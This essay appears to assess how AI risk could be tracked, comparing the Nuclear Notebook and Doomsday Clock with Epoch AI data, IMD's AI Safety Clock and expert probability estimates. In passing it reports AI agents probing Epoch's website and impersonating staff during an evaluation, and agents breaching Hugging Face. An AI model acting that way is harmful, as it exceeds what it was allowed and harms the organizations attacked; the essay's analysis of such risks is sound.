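The Notebook is free and widely used. CSIS (2023), a Washington think tank, lists it among the sources that are "particularly helpful" for comparing countries. Indians and Pakistanis use it to see what the other side has. In 2000 the Japanese learned from it that the United States had once kept nuclear weapons on the islands of Chichi Jima and Iwo Jima. Video versions now get 80,000 to 100,000 views each. The tables in the SIPRI yearbook summarize the Notebook, and Ploughshares' *About the World Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Report* explains that its table compiles the Notebook authors' estimates, so finding the same number in all three places is not independent confirmation.

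### Who counts for AI?

Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI, comes closest to the Notebook. Its *Publications* page for the first 18 days of November 2026 includes estimates of chip shipments, of Anthropic's spending on computing (nearly $10 billion in the third quarter) and of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. In an earlier issue, Stewart (2026) described trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. This work resembles counting missiles, because chips and buildings are physical objects and the people who buy and ship them leave records.

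Epoch AI also tries to measure what models can do. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale.

Researchers have recorded harmful outcomes in the AI Incident Database since 2018. It had 861 entries by December 2024, half of them from 2022 or later. But it covers only the most newsworthy cases, according to a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists newsletter (2026). The count could rise because AI is doing more harm, because more people use it or because reporters are more interested, and readers can't separate these causes using the total alone.

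Two other projects have wider aims. Stanford's AI Index, published yearly since 2017, gathers figures on research, investment, performance, policy and public opinion, many of them from other groups. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade the leading companies on how they manage risk. Safety practices are hard to observe from outside a company, so grades may be the best available measure, but they rest on judgment, and the institute campaigns against some of what these companies are doing.

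A reader still has to consult all four sources to learn how much computing power a company has, what its models can do, what has gone wrong and how well the company manages risk.

### Silos stay put

China began building its three new silo fields in 2020, and analysts have watched them ever since. In spring 2024 they saw covers go up over more than 30 silos at one field and could infer that crews were probably repairing faulty lids. The unit of measurement, a single warhead, is also the same in 2026 as it was in 1987.

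AI capabilities have no such unit. On November 4, 2026, Epoch changed the statistical method behind its index, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Less than two weeks later, Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depended on how Epoch handled perfect scores. Perfect scores are a problem because a test can't distinguish between two models that both get everything right. Many tests are also flawed. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR also report that skills that matter for AI research "are getting harder to measure."

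Outsiders also can't see the newest models. On December 4 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of the company's best public one, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Analysts can use satellite photographs to find a missile silo that a government never mentioned, but they couldn't have found these three models that way.

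Even estimates of computing power can be badly wrong. The same day, a cofounder of Anthropic said that people often overestimated how much computing went into its models, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, many of them far fewer. Willison (2025) recorded a similar case in March 2025, when Anthropic contacted a writer after publication to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

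The mistake matters because some proposals for controlling AI depend on monitoring very large clusters of chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, called the news "really bad" for these proposals because developers might build dangerous models on unmonitored clusters. Another member replied that the news was about "most" models, so the strongest ones might have used more.

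The amount of computing power used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its abilities, just as, in Kristensen and Korda's account, the size of a plutonium stockpile is an imperfect guide to the number of warheads. Epoch AI has warned that a single total for training can understate a model's abilities, because training a model to reason seems to add more ability per operation than the earlier stage. The estimate is harder to make for AI because plutonium at least sets an upper limit on the number of warheads, while researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing.

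Good numbers therefore often depend on companies' willingness to share them. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic proposed three measurements in September: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also promises to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. In November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that companies rarely share such data. Pretraining loss leaves out the later training in which models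 learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

New START data gave the Notebook official totals to work backward from, and these disclosures could serve the same purpose for AI. But companies could stop making them, and no treaty requires them to continue. Governments have cut back on nuclear disclosures too. The Trump administration withheld the size of the US stockpile for three years, Britain announced in 2021 that it would no longer give figures for its operational stockpile, and Russia ended its data exchange even though a treaty required it. An AI Notebook could simply list what each company discloses, so that readers notice when a company stops publishing a number.

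### Is six issues a year too slow?

Suppose someone had written about the best AI models for the Bulletin's November 2026 issue and finished in late October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had just put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra joint first on Epoch's index. Before the next issue was due in January, the article would have needed several corrections:

- On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record of 174.
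- In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and by November 17 the two new models held the top two places.
- On December 4 Anthropic corrected outsiders' ideas about how much computing its models used.

An article that ranks models is a poor fit for a bimonthly magazine. Yearly reports have the same problem, which is why the International AI Safety Report added updates between editions. But the Bulletin also publishes online all year, so the problem applies only to its magazine.

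Late disclosure often delays news of AI incidents more than the printing schedule does, since even a daily newspaper can't report an attack it hasn't heard about. In October, AI agents attacked Epoch's website during a safety evaluation by another organization, Trajectory Labs. They probed the site for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but reached no private data. Epoch published its report on November 13. Most details of the Hugging Face breach in July didn't become public until late August.

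### Why speed makes corrections more valuable

When a field moves fast, more claims go out of date each year, and people keep repeating them. A news site has little reason to return to old articles and mark their errors. The Notebook covers the same countries repeatedly, and each time it has to repeat its old number or explain the change, which makes correction routine. FAS once announced that a new overview in the Bulletin had cut the estimate of China's stockpile to about 200, half the previous figure.

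An AI column could work in the same way. It might update the same 20 figures every two months and note which earlier ones were wrong. It would be stale as news, but it would help a legislator who had drafted a bill around an estimate of computing power. The editors would need to keep the old series running whenever a method changed. Epoch scored Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October and Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, but it changed its method in between, so the two scores may be on different scales.

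This only works for things that people can define once and keep counting. Chips, data centers, spending and the time between an incident and its disclosure would suit it fairly well. Capability scores would suit it less well, and nobody has a good unit for how dangerous a model is. The Notebook has a similar limit, since it counts warheads but doesn't estimate the chance of a nuclear war.

### What if the decisive years come first?

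*AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades. If the *AI 2027* timeline is roughly right, an institution built to last until 2066 looks like a strange use of money. A new magazine could easily spend three years finding good editors, authors and readers, and by then the important decisions might already have been made.

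The Bulletin's founders were in a hurry too, and by its own account the Bulletin "began as an emergency action." Within four years they had failed to prevent an arms race, but Lapp's fallout estimates and the Notebook came after that. Rabinowitch had also expected educating people about the scientific age to take "a long, sustained effort." This history is only partly encouraging, because people still had decades after 1949 to argue about the bomb, and those who fear superintelligence most doubt that they would get a second chance.

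Short timelines are a good reason to start with what will be useful soonest. Funding an existing data series, or a regular column in an existing publication, could produce something useful within months, while an endowment or a famous name would take much longer to help. Record-keeping makes sense whether timelines are short or long. Even two years of dated claims and outcomes would help a government decide in 2028 whether to believe a company, and nobody in 2040 will be able to collect what companies promised in 2026 unless someone saved it.

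Cost is a weak argument against preparing for both possibilities. The Bulletin's entire revenue for 2025 would have covered less than an hour of Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Finding staff may be harder than finding money. Norris worked on the Notebook for decades, and an analyst who expects everything to be settled by 2029 may not want to start a job like that.

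## Would a Doomsday Clock for AI inform people?

Far more people know the Doomsday Clock than will ever read the Nuclear Notebook. They can understand that midnight stands for catastrophe without knowing anything about warheads. A clock for AI might reach people who will never read an open letter or a 150-page assessment. Whether they would learn anything from it depends on how its keepers set the time.

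### How the board sets the hands

The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the clock for the Bulletin's cover in 1947, when the publication changed from a newsletter into a magazine. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye," according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. Rabinowitch moved them to three minutes to midnight in 1949, after the first Soviet bomb test. He continued to set them until 1973, as Rachel Bronson explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*.

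A board then took over setting the time. The Science and Security Board now does this in consultation with the Board of Sponsors, and the Bulletin announces the time every January. CNN (2018) reported that the members met each June and November to consider whether humanity was safer or at greater risk than a year earlier, and how the present compared with all the years since the Clock began.

Daniel Holz, who chairs the board, described the process in February 2026 to Liron Shapira, host of the interview show Doom Debates. Experts on each subject write papers and present them to the rest of the board. The biologists usually give the most frightening presentation. The members then talk until they agree on a time, with "no math involved." Bronson said in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* that this makes the experts very uncomfortable, because they have to drop all nuance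 and say whether things are getting better or worse.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Langsdorf liked how it looked |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | The United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | They signed the partial test ban |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The Cold War ended and both sides agreed to cut their arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea had tested a bomb, and the Bulletin began to count climate change |
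| 2020 | 100 seconds | Leaders abandoned arms control and neglected the climate |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Russia had invaded Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders had failed to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | The major powers had become more aggressive and cooperated less |

### What do 85 seconds measure?

The clock's settings can only rank years by danger. Anyone can understand that the board considers 2026, set at 85 seconds to midnight, more dangerous than 1991, set at 17 minutes. But the Bulletin does not claim that the danger has grown twelvefold, even though 17 minutes is 12 times as long as 85 seconds, and the settings are not probabilities. In Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Death of the Doomsday Clock* (2026), a blogger asked what a 4-second change from 89 seconds means. Readers can learn from the change that the board thinks the danger has increased, but the number of seconds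 adds almost nothing.

The board also has little room left to move the hands closer to midnight. It moved them by 30 seconds in 2017 and again in 2018, by 20 in 2020, by 10 in 2023 and by one in 2025. That year it told readers to take even a single second as a sign of extreme danger, so readers can no longer learn much from the size of a move. James Ball complained in the New Statesman (2023) that the hands have never been more than 17 minutes from midnight, which he compared to a scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. His arithmetic is about right, because 17 minutes is 1.2 percent of a day.

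Critics also dislike the lack of a published formula. Holz would like one too, and has started work on a "doomsday equation." He has found that the links between dangers matter most. Each danger alone produces a reasonable-sounding number, but even mild links change the total radically. Somebody would therefore have to guess how much climate change raises the chance of nuclear war. A formula would let readers see that guess, change it and see how the result changes, though it wouldn't make the Clock objective.

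### One clock for several dangers

The blogger at Lawyers, Guns & Money thought the Clock made more sense when it showed only the experts' opinion about nuclear war. In *Nuclear threats?* (2023), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, gives a better reason to separate nuclear war from climate change. He points out that nuclear risk can rise and fall within weeks, while climate change is neither sudden nor quick to fix. A countdown therefore suits nuclear risk much better than climate change.

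Combining the risks in one clock also hides which one moved the hands. The University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) singles out the coming end of New START as a reason for the January move, but the board also discussed climate, biology, AI and autocracy. Outsiders can't tell how many of the four seconds were for AI, and the board members probably couldn't either.

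Holz defends the Clock's single time by asking how anyone would separate the causes. If an AI system in a nuclear command center hallucinates an attack and a war follows, he doesn't know whether to blame AI or nuclear weapons. The causes do overlap, but his board's experts already report on each subject separately before they combine their views. The Bulletin could print an arrow for each danger next to the time, pointing up, down or sideways, without having to decide how to divide the blame.

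### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Doomsday Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight, and a year later the Bulletin moved it back to 12. The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that the Clock was further from midnight in 1962 than in the much calmer 2007.

In a Q&A that Middle East Transparent reposted, the Bulletin says it did not move the Clock during the crisis because too little was known then about the standoff or how it would end. Afterwards the two governments installed a direct telephone line and signed the test ban. Rabinowitch also thought the Clock should show lasting changes in the level of danger, not every turn in the struggle between the powers. By that standard he was right not to move it, but people could not have used the Clock that October to judge their chance of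 being killed that week.

Many people seem to expect a clock to work as an alarm. The blogger at Lawyers, Guns & Money mistakenly wrote that the hands came closest to midnight during the Cuban crisis. The Bulletin can move the hands at any time, but Bronson told The Walrus that it chose not to move them when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 because the board had already accounted for the rising tension. It moved them the following January. A yearly clock for AI would have the same delay, and the best public model can change twice in a month.

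### Does yearly alarm wear off?

In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight*, a reporter who had watched the announcements for a decade admitted feeling "numb and cynical" about them. Ball wrote in the New Statesman that a setting of 90 seconds to midnight suggests it is already too late, and that the yearly news frightens some people without leading them to do anything useful. Scientific American's *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (2018), about that year's setting, argued that the gesture undermines the Bulletin's mission of putting events into context.

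These are the opinions of people who write about the news, and a reporter who has to cover the Clock every January will tire of it sooner than someone who hears about it once. Most of the evidence on how the public responds is anecdotal. The Bulletin has reported that the Clock draws more daily visitors to its website than any other feature. That is good evidence of curiosity, but not that the visitors understood the risks better or did anything about them.

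The Bulletin's main reply is that the critics expect too much of a symbol. Bronson says the Clock works because it is simple and blunt and gives people something to talk about. The same list of questions and answers, in a copy posted by Transcend, calls it "not a forecasting tool." This is a fair answer to people who want a formula. But Holz also told Shapira that the board considers this "the most dangerous moment ever in the history of the clock." That is a claim about the world, so readers are entitled to ask for the evidence even if the Clock is a metaphor.

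### AI in the January 2026 statement

The statement that accompanied the move to 85 seconds has one paragraph mainly about AI. In it, the Bulletin mentions worries about the accuracy of language models, including their tendency to "hallucinate." It warns that the United States, Russia and China are building AI into their defense sectors, and criticizes the Trump administration for revoking an executive order on AI safety. It also expects AI to spread false information, which would make it harder to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. An earlier paragraph covers the possibility of AI helping someone design a new pathogen.

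Two of the four recommendations involve AI. The board wants the three powers to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command and control, and wants countries to cooperate to keep AI from being used to create biological threats. Neither recommendation deals with the companies that train the most capable models.

In a longer supplement, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board accepts that AI is fairly harmless in military logistics but worries about its use in decisions to fire weapons. It warns that even if a human always makes the final nuclear decision, that person might depend too much on a system nobody can see inside. The next several paragraphs cover disinformation, cuts to American science and weapons in space.

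Neither text explicitly discusses the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI, the danger that most worries the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. The board knows its own subjects best, and in January 2026 the Hugging Face breach was still six months away. But Holz, the board's chair, told Shapira that he saw a 10 or 20 percent chance of people losing control of a superintelligent AI by 2050, with a lot of uncertainty, though he was "more fuzzy" about what would happen next.

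Shapira objected that someone could read the whole statement without learning this. Holz said the board does discuss misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend), and that misalignment is one of the reasons for concern about AI. He conceded that "we may not explicitly list it" and promised to read the statement again. He also said the board treats all the dangers it considers equally and has only one number, which leaves no room for nuance.

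The Bulletin's views may be changing. In 2024 Bronson, then its chief executive, said the board was "not yet convinced" that AI was an existential threat. In September 2026 Holz called it an extremely urgent one, according to *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The board will not say whether it agrees until January.

### A clock for AI alone

IMD, a Swiss business school, launched an AI Safety Clock in September 2024. It tracks "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence," which IMD defines as AI that can do most things well, acts without human oversight and could cause significant harm. The clock covers one technology, so readers at least know that any movement is about AI.

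According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page, the researchers look at three things:

- sophistication, or how well AI reasons and solves problems
- autonomy, or how far it can act without people
- execution, or how much it can do in the physical world, from power grids to weapons

The researchers also consider regulation and companies' own safety policies, which could move the clock's hands back. They draw on a dashboard that collects material from more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, as well as their own reading and experts' opinions.

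Michael Wade, the professor who created the clock, wrote in Time that it was "based on hard data." That claim is difficult to accept without seeing how IMD converts the data into minutes. IMD's explanation of its method gives neither weights nor scores for the three factors, so someone with the same 3,470 feeds could not reproduce the result. A large number of feeds also doesn't help much if a few people then decide what they mean. The Bulletin relies on judgment too, but Holz openly acknowledges it.

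The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight and had reached 24 by 2025. In September 2025, IMD (2025) moved it four minutes to 20, its biggest step so far. IMD (2026) moved it to 18 in March, citing four major model releases within 25 days, the spread of AI agents in business, and the Pentagon's push for military AI. The announcement also covers job cuts at Amazon and deals to sell chips. These are important, but their connection to losing control of AI isn't obvious, and without weights a reader can't tell whether they affected the clock.

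Comparing clocks makes the problem worse. IMD's 18 minutes is further from midnight than the Bulletin's 17 minutes in 1991, the safest setting in its history. A reader who knew both might conclude that AI in 2026 is less worrying than nuclear weapons were after the Cold War, which Wade surely doesn't mean. When he introduced the clock at 29 minutes, he wrote that we were "about halfway" to uncontrolled AI, so he seems to have meant it to cover a single hour. A third clock, *The AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) from the website INHUMAIN.AI, stood at eight minutes in February 2026, when the Bulletin's stood at 85 seconds and IMD's at 20 minutes.

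Midnight also means different things on the two clocks. For the Bulletin it is the catastrophe itself, while for IMD it is the point at which uncontrolled AI *could* do great harm, and people could pass that point without noticing.

### Would probabilities work better?

A probability has a fixed meaning that a clock time lacks. If one person thinks something has a 10 percent chance of happening by 2030 and another thinks 40 percent, they disagree by a known amount about the same thing. To give these numbers, they have to agree on what counts and by when. Before answering Shapira's question about the chance of doom, Holz defined doom as the end of civilization from any cause and assumed a period of about a century. He then gave a range centered on 30 or 40 percent, perhaps up to 50, which nobody could have worked out from a clock set at 85 seconds to midnight.

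People can also check probabilities afterwards if the event will be settled soon. A common method is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 10 percent chance to an event that happened scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, while one who gave it 70 percent scores 0.09. People can compare forecasters' scores over many questions to decide whom to listen to.

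Forecasts of extinction can't be scored this way, because nobody would be left to score them. Forecasters can build a record on smaller events, such as whether an AI agent will break into another company's systems by a certain date, but a good record on those is only weak evidence that their extinction forecasts are accurate. IMD calls most experts' predictions in this area speculative and compares predicting uncontrolled AI to a lottery bet when nobody knows "if a ticket exists." That is a good reason to distrust any number, whether it is given in minutes to midnight or as a percentage.

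Ordinary people may also have a poor sense of what these numbers mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about AI. The median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 percent during the event, and people who knew least about the subject beforehand tended to shift most. Estimates that shift so far in one evening are better evidence about the audience than about AI, though people may have had good reasons to change their minds. AI researchers are better informed, but their estimates vary widely too.

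Experts and the public may also interpret the same number differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI company, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Almost nobody outside would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The public's reaction seems more sensible to me, since being very unsure whether a plane will crash is also a reason not to board it.

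### The September warnings

An example from early September 2026 shows how the methods differ. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, explains that such claims were not new in AI circles. This one spread because safety researchers still inside the companies supported it. One of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. But Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI ‘could kill us all’* (2026) reported that Hubinger also called the current risk "low" and was worried about what would happen if AI systems could improve themselves.

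The Doomsday Clock did not move. The board could consider the warnings in January, along with the end of New START and the other events of 2026. If it moves the hands to 80 seconds to midnight, readers won't know whether Hubinger influenced the decision. Holz responded much faster on his own. When an interviewer asked him later in September about researchers' 10 percent estimates, he welcomed the chance to discuss the risk openly around the world.

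IMD's dashboard presumably picked up the news, but the clock still stood at 18 minutes in early September. The earlier Hugging Face breach is a harder test of the clock. In March, IMD had listed signs that might move the clock next, including AI models that coordinate with other AI systems and act more independently. In July, OpenAI's agents did roughly that. The details emerged slowly, so the researchers may have needed more time. But since they had named the sign in advance, they should have quickly explained to readers whether the breach counted.

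Hubinger's own statement was more informative than either clock. He named an outcome, a period and a rough probability, and he separated a low risk now from a much higher one later, which a clock with one hand can't show. The period matters when comparing estimates. If the risk were the same every year, more than 10 percent in a decade would mean more than 1 percent a year, while Holz's 35 percent in a century would mean about 0.4 percent. Hubinger's smaller number therefore describes the more urgent danger, even though it covers only AI and Holz's covers everything.

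Even so, nobody could tell from the statement whether Hubinger had become more worried or had said in public what he already believed. Tang's account suggests that at least some of his colleagues were saying what they already believed. To tell the difference, someone would have to ask the same few dozen experts the same dated questions every three months and publish every answer, not just the average. The Bulletin could do this with its own board, starting with the question Holz has already answered, and still put a clock on the cover.

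## Can the Bulletin itself fill this role for AI?

The Bulletin already has a famous name, an archive going back to 1945 and an editor for AI, so using it would be much easier than starting from nothing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued for this in *Stopping the Clock on catastrophic AI risk*, an article in the anniversary issue of December 2025. The summary that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) printed with the article contains an argument in five steps:

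1. AI is already capable enough to create new global risks and make existing ones worse.
2. Some of the most powerful companies on Earth are driving its development.
3. It is becoming entangled in high-stakes rivalry between countries.
4. The need for independent voices on its science, risks and governance has therefore never been greater.
5. The Bulletin is well placed to provide them.

Another difficulty is that experts are "nowhere near a consensus view on what the next decade of AI holds," according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in Goudarzi's *Introduction* (2025).

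The first three steps are hard to dispute, especially since the Hugging Face breach. They also support the fourth, because the companies that know most about AI and the governments competing over it all have a stake in what people believe about it. The last step is weaker, because the earlier steps would equally support any independent publisher with good editors, including one not yet founded. The lack of consensus also makes the job harder, since independent experts will contradict each other and an editor has to help readers make sense of that. The case for the Bulletin in particular depends on its work on AI so far.

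### How AI entered the magazine

AI began at the Bulletin as a small part of a larger subject, "disruptive technologies," in which Mecklin (2018) also included cyberweapons, synthetic biology and advanced robotics. In 2020 he told the Columbia Journalism Review that the Bulletin's focus was about 40 percent nuclear issues and 40 percent climate, with disruptive technologies as a kind of "threat multiplier" for both. On this view, AI matters mainly because it could make a nuclear war or the climate crisis worse, and many of the Bulletin's writers still approach it that way.

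Coverage grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The September 2023 issue was about AI, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote its introduction on Mecklin's behalf, according to a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). The same newsletter promoted an article that said people who worry about humanity should be more scared of humans than of AI. In October the Bulletin interviewed Yoshua Bengio, one of the most worried of the leading AI researchers. Sara Goudarzi wrote in a review of the year for subscribers that AI had taken up "a generous amount of real estate" in 2023 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

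Goudarzi, the editor for AI and disruptive technologies, was a skeptic. On the day the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement on extinction, Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies would release and keep improving a technology they feared, suggested that "maybe it's time to put the brakes on," and wondered whether the loudest voices were the clearest about what AI could do. The only outside reaction in the article was Emily Bender's joke about pulling off the industry's mask. Goudarzi added that language models predict text without actual understanding and "aren't very good at innovating."

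The article's question about the companies was good, and their usual answer, that less responsible rivals would build AI anyway, has not satisfied many people. But the article's description of the models quickly went out of date. By the summer of 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Readers who had relied on the article would not have expected either.

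A week after Goudarzi's article appeared, Mecklin told the Columbia Journalism Review that Goudarzi had "simply said the statement had been issued" and mentioned differing opinions. That understates the article's skepticism, much of which was Goudarzi's own. Mecklin's broader defense, that the Bulletin's contributors had always disagreed, was more convincing. He cited "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century," which the Bulletin's chief executive had co-written the month before, although it appeared in Newsweek rather than the Bulletin.

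The Bulletin itself offers better examples. In July 2023 it published *artificial escalation*, a piece on AI and nuclear risk by Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark, three leaders of the Future of Life Institute. The next year it ran a quite different article, excerpted in CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*. The article compared AI to a nuclear winter, with complex and uncertain effects spreading through society, and criticized commentators for bracing for "machine overlords" while disinformation and polarization were already doing damage. So the Bulletin has published both people who fear advanced AI and people who think that fear is a distraction, though readers had to compare the articles themselves.

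### Who writes about AI, and what about?

A sample of 17 articles, from about the start of 2025 to October 2026, gives a rough idea of who writes for the Bulletin and on what topics. Six come from the December 2025 issue, whose contributors the Bulletin named in its newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Five come from its *artificial intelligence* list, from around January 2025, and two from its *large language models* list. The other four are by Slovic and Lin, Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (on the Nobel laureates), Jeremy Hsu (on visa fees), and the cosmologist Hiranya Peiris.

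The table sorts them by main subject, going by their titles and summaries.

| Main subject | Articles | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and other military uses | 6 | Nuclear and security scholars, a psychologist, a naval officer, a cosmologist and two Bulletin editors |
| Propaganda, fakes and online division | 3 | Disinformation researchers, a political scientist, a writer and a data scientist |
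| AI policy, industry and surveillance | 3 | A policy analyst, a lawyer and a journalist |
| How AI works and which concerns deserve attention | 3 | An editorial fellow (twice) and a computer scientist |
| Biosecurity | 1 | Two policy researchers |
| Catastrophic AI risk in general | 1 | Ó hÉigeartaigh |

Computing specialists wrote only two of the 17 articles. In one, Walter Scheirer urged President Trump to focus on "real—not speculative—concerns." No author appears to work for a frontier developer. Scholars of policy, law, security or society wrote more than half of the articles, and Abi Olvera, the editorial fellow, also wrote two. The 2026 fellowship in the same subject suggests that the Bulletin sees fellows as a way to build expertise.

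None of the 17 is mainly about how people might lose control of advanced AI, though Ó hÉigeartaigh's probably comes closest. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin reported the laureates' fear that people were losing control, but that fear was mostly about nuclear decisions.

This small sample has a known gap because it includes only one article linked to *The AI Power Trip*, a project on AI developers' power funded by the Future of Life Institute. Goudarzi's review of 2025, in a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), was also about Big Tech's influence. A full count would therefore show more articles on company power and more work by journalists. It would be less likely to include many articles by people who train frontier models.

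### What nuclear expertise adds

Slovic and Lin's October 2026 article shows how much a nuclear specialist can add. They open with Jacob Coxon's warning about superintelligence, but set the subject aside because developers agree superintelligence doesn't exist yet. They look instead at what present systems could do while people are still nominally in charge.

Their argument starts with psychology. Psychic numbing can make a million deaths register as little more than a number. Leaders also have limited attention. In a crisis, they can easily imagine saving troops or stopping an attack, but the ruined farmland, famine and collapse of health care after a nuclear war seem vague, so they put the immediate goal first.

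The main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, which Slovic and Lin take from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could either fight and win or end sooner, with no more deaths of American troops, by dropping a nuclear weapon on a major city. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent among people told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 percent, among those told it would kill 2 million.

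The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, so the comparison did make people notice the difference. But 100,000 deaths looked moderate next to 2 million, and support for using one strike or the other rose to 40 percent.

The participants had clear casualty figures, so Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information from AI would not be enough by itself. If they are right, it also matters which options an AI system in a military headquarters shows together. They warn that a Pentagon review meant to give the president "more options" for using nuclear weapons could make their use more likely.

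AI adds pressure because warnings, images and interpretations can arrive faster than people can absorb them. Slovic and Lin describe an exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official suspects that the movement is preparation for something worse. An engineer testing that system would probably check whether it had identified the launchers, but Slovic and Lin explain why a correct detection could be dangerous even when nobody has lied.

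They had been working on this for years. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* lists their 2020 chapter, "The caveman and the bomb in the digital age." Recent events had also made the subject urgent. Biddle wrote about a September scare involving AI in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), and complained that the tech world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one.

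The article has stronger evidence about people than about AI. As Slovic and Lin describe it, the experiment involved no AI, and the participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, with no advisers and no responsibility for the result. A president might do better or worse. The experiment also suggests that a well-designed AI briefing could help, since the right comparison made people reject the larger strike.

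Slovic and Lin deliberately leave aside AI that acts on its own goals. A general who relied on AI would also want to know how its developer trained it, whether it might mislead its users, and whether anyone's tests would reveal this. Those questions need a different kind of expert. The editors filed the article under nuclear weapons rather than AI, which seems right.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in the magazine AI Frontiers, covers the same subject and concludes more cheerfully that AI won't start a nuclear war "anytime soon." The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest, because both put humans at the center of the danger. But the AI Frontiers article presents the Doomsday Clock's move to 85 seconds to midnight as a sign of how much people fear AI in nuclear decisions. The board had many other reasons for the move, and a Bulletin editor would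 probably have caught the mistake.

### What would AI researchers lose by relying on it?

AI shares the Bulletin's space and attention with nuclear weapons, climate change and biosecurity. It has been fairly well covered lately. In the December 2025 issue, four of the 12 main articles were in the technology section, as many as in the nuclear section, while climate and biosecurity had two each. But one of the four was chiefly about social media, and the Bulletin, with six issues a year, can't give a third of each issue to technology.

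A crisis makes the competition worse. During the Iran crisis of June 2025, readers wanted to hear from the Bulletin's nuclear experts, and the editors would have been foolish to offer anything else. The next war may well coincide with an important development in AI. Mecklin has said that the Bulletin covers "the most important things first and most strongly," but that rule doesn't help much when two of its subjects could each end civilization.

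A second problem is that the Bulletin earned its reputation in another science. People trusted Rabinowitch and his colleagues on the bomb because they understood the physics, and that trust doesn't automatically extend to machine learning. The chair of the Science and Security Board is an astrophysicist, and the two members who joined in 2026 are known for their work in nuclear and cyber policy. Peiris, whose article is listed in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Posts tagged with ‘Nuclear Weapons and AI’* as "AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice," is a cosmologist. Physicists can write well about AI, but readers have no special reason to ask them whether a model can fool its testers.

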